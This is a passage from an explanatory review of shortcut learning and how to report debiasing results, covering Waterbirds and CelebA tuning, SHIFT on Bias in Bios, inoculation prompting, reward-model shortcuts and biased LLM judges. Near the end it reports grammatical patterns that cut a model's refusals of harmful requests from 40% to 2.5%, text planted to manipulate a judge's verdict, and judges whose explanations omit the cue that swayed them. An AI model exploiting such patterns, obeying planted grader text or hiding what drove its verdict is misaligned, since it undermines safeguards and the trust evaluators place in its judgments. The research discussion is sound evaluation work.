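Liu and colleagues tested JTT with smaller validation sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% with the full set, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. The smallest set had about 60 pictures, perhaps seven of them waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the same reductions gave 81.1%, 81.1%, 81.1% and 82.2%. (Their caption says that accuracy drops on CelebA, but the figures show the drop on Waterbirds.)

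The CelebA result is surprising because a twentieth of that validation set is 993 pictures, perhaps eight of them of blond men. The search may have contained few settings that looked good on such a small sample, or Liu and colleagues may have been lucky in the sample they drew. The model chosen with the smallest set was slightly better than the one chosen with the full set. One sample of each size isn't enough to conclude that eight pictures of blond men are usually sufficient.

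The problem is much worse in Delzer and Bender's experiments, where most validation sets had two pictures from each of the rarest groups. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 40% gets both pictures right 16% of the time. Among 20 independent models like this, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right.

Delzer and Bender chose this design because they expect safety-critical applications, such as medical diagnosis, to have little data and the same skew in the training and validation sets. They argue that validation sets with plenty of examples from rare groups made tuning artificially easy in earlier papers, so the reported results overestimated how well the methods would work in practice.

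Finding the groups automatically would not solve this. Delzer and Bender also ran the methods with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters pictures by which parts influenced the network's decision. SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Wrong labels add further error to accuracies already based on a handful of pictures.

### What a fair report states

A reader needs to know which data the researchers used for tuning, how common the cue was in those data, how many examples the smallest group had, and whether anyone labeled the groups. "No group labels" should mean none in either training or validation. Lee and colleagues found that three of the four debiasing papers they examined didn't describe model selection. The fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples.

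The report should also name the selection rule and apply it to every method, including standard training. Shrestha and colleagues recommend comparing results across several tuning distributions. At a minimum, this means giving both test accuracies for the model selected on average accuracy and for the model selected on worst-group accuracy. Both selections can use the same trained models, so the second takes almost no extra compute.

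Trying more settings gives researchers more chances to find a good model, or one that merely looks good. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of step size and penalty for standard training. For LfF, they also searched over five values of *q*, for up to 15 combinations. If all settings were equally good and someone reported accuracy on the same 50 examples used for selection, the best of 15 would look almost 6 points better than the best of three. Liu and colleagues avoided that error by using a separate test set, but they still had more chances to find a setting that suited the data for LfF than for standard training.

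Equal tuning budgets are hard to define. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings per method, which covers JTT's possibilities more thinly than standard training's, because JTT has six settings to tune and standard training has four. Some methods also need a more thorough search than others. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy for the five best combinations ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% with label reweighting, but only from 71.4% to 72.0% with group reweighting. Computing time is another measure of the budget. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments, the full search for JTT took 14.8 times as long as a single run of TAB. Readers can judge whether a comparison is fair if the report gives the number of combinations, the range of each setting and the total computing time.

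The last item is the number of seeds and how researchers used them. Idrissi and colleagues ran every combination five times and selected on the results, so one lucky run is less likely to decide the choice. Shrestha and colleagues ran each method on CelebA and GQA-OOD only once, so differences of a point or two in those columns could be due to the seed. Researchers who can do more runs should retrain the selected setting with new seeds before reporting it, because the selected runs are likely to have been lucky.

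## Clean and biased accuracy in work on large language models

A large language model first learns from a huge collection of text, which its developers usually keep secret, and then from smaller sets of examples, a step called *fine-tuning*. It can pick up shortcuts at either stage. The cue behind a shortcut may also be in the prompt (the text the model receives) or in a reward signal, an automatic score that training is designed to increase. Researchers still compare a model's accuracy on examples where the cue helps with its accuracy on examples where the cue misleads, but they often have to build both test sets themselves.

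### Professors and nurses

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used it to build a training set of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

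Reweighting can't help here, because the training data contain no conflicting examples to give more weight to.

The paper reports how often the predictions match the profession (*P*) and how often they match the gender (*G*). On a conflicting biography, a prediction matches the gender exactly when it is wrong about the profession. With *a* and *c* as the accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples, this gives

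$$P = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + (1-c)}{2},$$

so *a* = *P* + *G* − ½, *c* = *P* − *G* + ½, and the accuracy gap is 2*G* − 1. Since every training biography is aligned, *a* is also the accuracy to expect on an ordinary test set with equal numbers of both professions. The last two columns of the table use these formulas. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned | Conflicting |
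|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

SHIFT is the method that Marks and colleagues propose. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People can often tell what a feature responds to, which is rarely true of single neurons. The method has four steps:

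1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original training data.

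Removing the features raised accuracy on conflicting biographies by 60 points and lowered it on aligned ones by about 7. The classifier trained on balanced data is also about 7 points less accurate on aligned biographies than the standard one, so the drop seems to be the normal result of no longer using a perfectly predictive cue.

The retraining step is a strict test because gender still predicts profession perfectly in the retraining data. The classifier could have relearned the shortcut if the remaining features had encoded gender clearly, but it relied on gender slightly less.

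Marks and colleagues also used the balanced set's gender labels to choose which 55 features to remove. This gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%, the same as when they chose the features by human judgment. (They report a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% for this version, but their other figures imply that, with four equal groups, no group could be below about 68%.) Removing 55 neurons chosen in the same way gave only 75.5%.

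### A normalised score, and larger models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test of the autoencoders themselves. A better autoencoder should separate gender from profession more cleanly, so removing its gender features should help more. Their score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

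where each *A* is profession accuracy on balanced data, before or after the removal or for a classifier trained directly on the intended task. For the table above, *S* is 0.86 for SHIFT and 0.69 for the concept bottleneck, which classifies biographies only by their similarity to a list of concepts.

The score makes different models and tasks easier to compare, but it leaves out accuracy on aligned examples, so two methods with the same score can have different accuracy gaps. The score is also unstable when the standard classifier is close to the ideal one, because its denominator is then small.

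Karvonen and colleagues automated the test by replacing the human in step 2 with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they adjusted its instructions, its ratings agreed moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also increased the number of removed features until the autoencoders' scores differed significantly. This is reasonable for ranking autoencoders, but the size of the differences then depends partly on a setting chosen to reveal them.

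*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the Bias in Bios test on the larger Gemma-2 models. Its method, CircuitLasso, finds important features by fitting a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. A person then picks out the gender-related features, as in SHIFT. Each table cell gives percentages for Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. A gender leakage of 50 is ideal.

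| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender leakage | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.9 / 69.6 / 70.8 | 87.4 / 79.5 / 78.2 | 24.4 / 4.1 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 72.8 / 77.1 | 54.0 / 51.6 / 52.8 | 76.0 / 43.7 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 77.5 / 81.5 | 50.1 / 50.7 / 50.3 | 75.8 / 50.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 94.2 / 96.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 / 51.3 | 89.0 / 92.4 / 90.3 |
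| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 95.1 / 96.9 | 50.6 / 52.8 / 50.5 | 88.7 / 92.9 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 95.1 / 95.7 | 49.4 / 50.2 / 50.0 | 91.4 / 91.7 / 90.5 |

On the Gemma models, removing features without retraining nearly eliminated gender leakage but recovered little accuracy. For Gemma-2-2B, the normalised score is 0.13 for SHIFT and 0.31 for CircuitLasso, although leakage alone would make both methods look successful. Retraining brought accuracy to 94% or more, so the remaining features still contained information about profession, but the old classifier's weights no longer suited them.

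On Gemma-2-9B, retrained CircuitLasso beats the "ideal" classifier trained on balanced data, for a normalised score of 1.05. The ideal classifier is therefore a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

The leakage column can't safely be converted into an accuracy gap. Yin and colleagues describe leakage as how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation, while the original test measured how often the classifier's predictions matched gender. Under the original definition, CircuitLasso's profession and gender figures for Pythia would mean at least 80.8% accuracy for every group, but its worst group has 75.8%.

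Yin and colleagues present CircuitLasso mainly as a faster method. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time a person needs to inspect the features. They don't report how much the accuracies vary between seeds, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Asking for the shortcut during training

Developers who know about a cue in their fine-tuning data can try *inoculation prompting*, in which they instruct the model to use the cue during training and drop the instruction afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews tagged as mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relationship. One of the instructions they added during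 training was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

The paper plots the accuracies on the reversed test as bars, without printing the numbers. On average over at least ten runs, the best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost by training with the cue. Even the worst did substantially better than a comparison method that only changes the prompt at test time. Instructions about an unrelated category, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than ones that named the right cue, so the benefit doesn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

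Wichers and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Suppose training pushes the model's use of the cue up to some level *T*\*. If the instruction alone already produces a level *T<sub>s</sub>*, training has less left to teach. The increase under a normal prompt is then roughly

$$k\,(T^{*} - T_s),$$

where *k* is how well the change carries over from one prompt to the other. With *T*\* = 70, *T<sub>s</sub>* = 50 and *k* = 0.9, use of the cue rises by 18 rather than by about 70.

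This also suggests choosing an instruction by how strongly it makes the untrained model use the cue. For the reviews, the measure was accuracy on aligned data minus accuracy on reversed data. Across instructions, this difference had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on the reversed test after fine-tuning.

They used that paired comparison only to choose instructions. They report the fine-tuned models' accuracy on reversed data but not on reviews in which the cue still works, so any loss of clean accuracy is unknown. A separate experiment found no significant loss, but it tested different models, which were trained with the instruction on data that lacked the cue.

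The missing figure matters because overcorrection raises accuracy on a reversed test, as it does on VQA-CP. In the formula, an instruction with *T<sub>s</sub>* above *T*\* makes the model use the cue less than before training, which would look like extra success on the reversed reviews. Wichers and colleagues saw this overcorrection in a toy experiment with other traits.

The shortcut can also come back. The inoculated model's accuracy on the reversed reviews fell when the test prompt told it to use ambiance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in models fine-tuned on harmful tasks. Prompts were more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if they produced internal states like those from the inoculation prompt, even when the wording was not especially similar. A biased test with one neutral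 prompt therefore measures reliance only under that prompt.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a subtler cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They fine-tuned the OLMo-2 language models on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in, and gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. They then asked the models for the same facts using either the usual pattern or one that belonged to another type of fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the usual pattern first.

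| Wording | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words, same pattern | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference when the pattern was right, so the models relied little on the sentence's meaning.

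Part of the drop in the first row may come from unfamiliar wording in general. The paraphrases are a rough control for this, since they keep the subject but use a new pattern. The smallest model scored 53% on them, only 11 points above its 42% with another subject's pattern. The difference was 24 points for the middle model and 44 for the largest. Misleading patterns therefore seem to explain most of the drop in the largest model but only a small part in the smallest. The paraphrases also differ in their words, so this comparison is less clean than Xiao and colleagues' background swaps.

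The test is much weaker for models whose training data are unknown. Shaib and colleagues count a pattern as familiar if the model answers correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise. They then compare accuracy on reworded versions of the two kinds of prompt. On a sentiment task with synonyms, accuracy fell from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B.

This procedure would produce a drop even if the model used no shortcut. Prompts that a model gets right are easier for it on average, and the same prompts with a few words replaced by synonyms will usually be easier too. The samples also look small, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's accuracies on this task are multiples of a sixth or a ninth. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on the data in question.

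There is better evidence that patterns can affect refusals. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but 2.5% when the researchers put a phrase with a pattern from reasoning exercises before each request.

### Shortcuts in reward models

Many chatbots learn from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. If *m* is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, the usual loss is

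$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which *m* is positive, so random guessing scores about 50%. If people tended to prefer longer or more flattering answers in the training data, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length or flattery.

RM-Bench, a widely used test of reward models, has three levels that closely match the usual split between aligned and conflicting examples. In Easy pairs, which are aligned, the better answer also has the more elaborate style. In Normal pairs, both answers have the same style. In Hard pairs, which are conflicting, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

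Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose PRISM, which targets several shortcuts together. PRISM rates each answer for features such as length, variety of vocabulary and flattery, using simple counts or another language model. Training then penalises correlation between these ratings and the reward, and uses a larger *m* for pairs with similar ratings, where the shortcuts can't separate the answers.

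*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the weight of each training pair. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness and tone, measures how much *m* changes, and gives less weight to pairs with larger changes. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in percent and the gap between Easy and Hard in percentage points.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
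|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

DynaCF raised Hard accuracy by 8.7 points on the smaller model and lowered Easy accuracy by only 0.2 points, although 50% on Hard pairs is still no better than guessing. The timing of the weights mattered a lot, since the pairs that encourage a shortcut depend on what the model has learned so far. When the weights were calculated once, before training, accuracy was lower than with standard training on all three levels (88.7%, 72.1% and 38.5%).

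On RM-Bench, Ye and colleagues found almost no correlation between PRISM's rewards and length, tone or flattery, yet PRISM scores the worse answer higher in most Hard pairs. These findings are compatible because the listed features don't include formatting, and a correlation over all answers can miss a preference within pairs. PRISM has the highest average in their RM-Bench table, but five of the twelve other models do better on Hard pairs. The table has no standard model trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost through debiasing.

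Eliminating the correlation between length and reward may not be the right goal. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of this correlation reflects real quality, since more detailed answers can be more useful. Penalising all of it would lower accuracy, as removing any informative feature would.

### Biased inputs to model judges

Language models also grade other models' answers. The cue can then be planted directly in the judge's input, with no training at all.

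Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark for bias in LLM judges. They took pairs of answers that people had compared and added one of 12 cues, such as a confident tone, a citation or a claim that most people prefer one answer. In one example, a wrong answer cites a book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, as proof that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They used a strong model to remove pairs in which the cue had changed which answer was better. They tested 18 judges and found substantial biases that varied between judges.

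Their bias measure counts only pairs that the judge got right before the change, so a judge that simply lacks knowledge doesn't look biased. This correction is sensible, but the measure still counts verdicts that change by chance. A judge that guesses gets half the pairs right, and half of those verdicts would change on a second attempt even without a cue. Running each judge twice on the unchanged pairs would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

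Other tests count how many verdicts stay the same, whether or not they are correct. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept only 9% of its verdicts after an angry rewrite that preserved the content, and Claude Opus kept about 42% after a sad one. These effects are very large for models released in 2026. But someone has to decide that tone is irrelevant, and for a customer-service chatbot it isn't, because an angry answer is worse.

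In the same paper, text addressed to the grader and inserted to manipulate its verdict raised Claude Haiku's accuracy as a judge from 74.6% to 88.1% in one setup. The paper suggests that Haiku treated the text as evidence against the answer containing it. Haiku was still using the planted text, even though it scored higher on the biased input.

A judge's written explanation may not mention the cue either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adds false labels to answers, such as that an expert or a language model wrote them, and checks whether a judge that changes its verdict mentions the label.

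Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven LLM judges and found that biased inputs shift their activations in consistent directions. Adding such a shift to a clean input reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from a biased input restored the normal score. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This is stronger evidence than a difference in scores alone, because the text stays the same and only the suspected mechanism changes.

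### Unknown training data and the choice of prompt

For most commercial language models, people outside the company can't draw an ordinary test set. Researchers can plant a cue during fine-tuning, as in the restaurant reviews, and then they know how often it worked in that data, but they can't know what the model learned about the cue earlier. When they test judges, they can compare inputs with and without a cue, which measures sensitivity to the cue but not how often it helps in practice.

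That share decides whether debiasing is worthwhile, as it did for the invented Models A and B. For a deployed chatbot, it is usually unknown and may differ between users, so papers should report accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples separately. Readers can then apply their own estimate of the share.

Sometimes the cue can't be identified even from the fine-tuning data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes datasets in which the way people selected the examples determines both the task and the persona of the answers. If every answer has the same persona, a held-out split has no conflicting examples, and the model may carry the persona over to unrelated prompts.

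The choice of prompt wording can also inflate results. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. The training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports generating ten rephrasings of one instruction and keeping the one that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour in the untrained model.

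Prompts therefore need to be chosen as carefully as other hyperparameters. Both papers choose prompts by the model's behaviour before training, which avoids selecting them by their final test scores. A comparison is still unfair if researchers try ten wordings for the new method and only one for the baseline.
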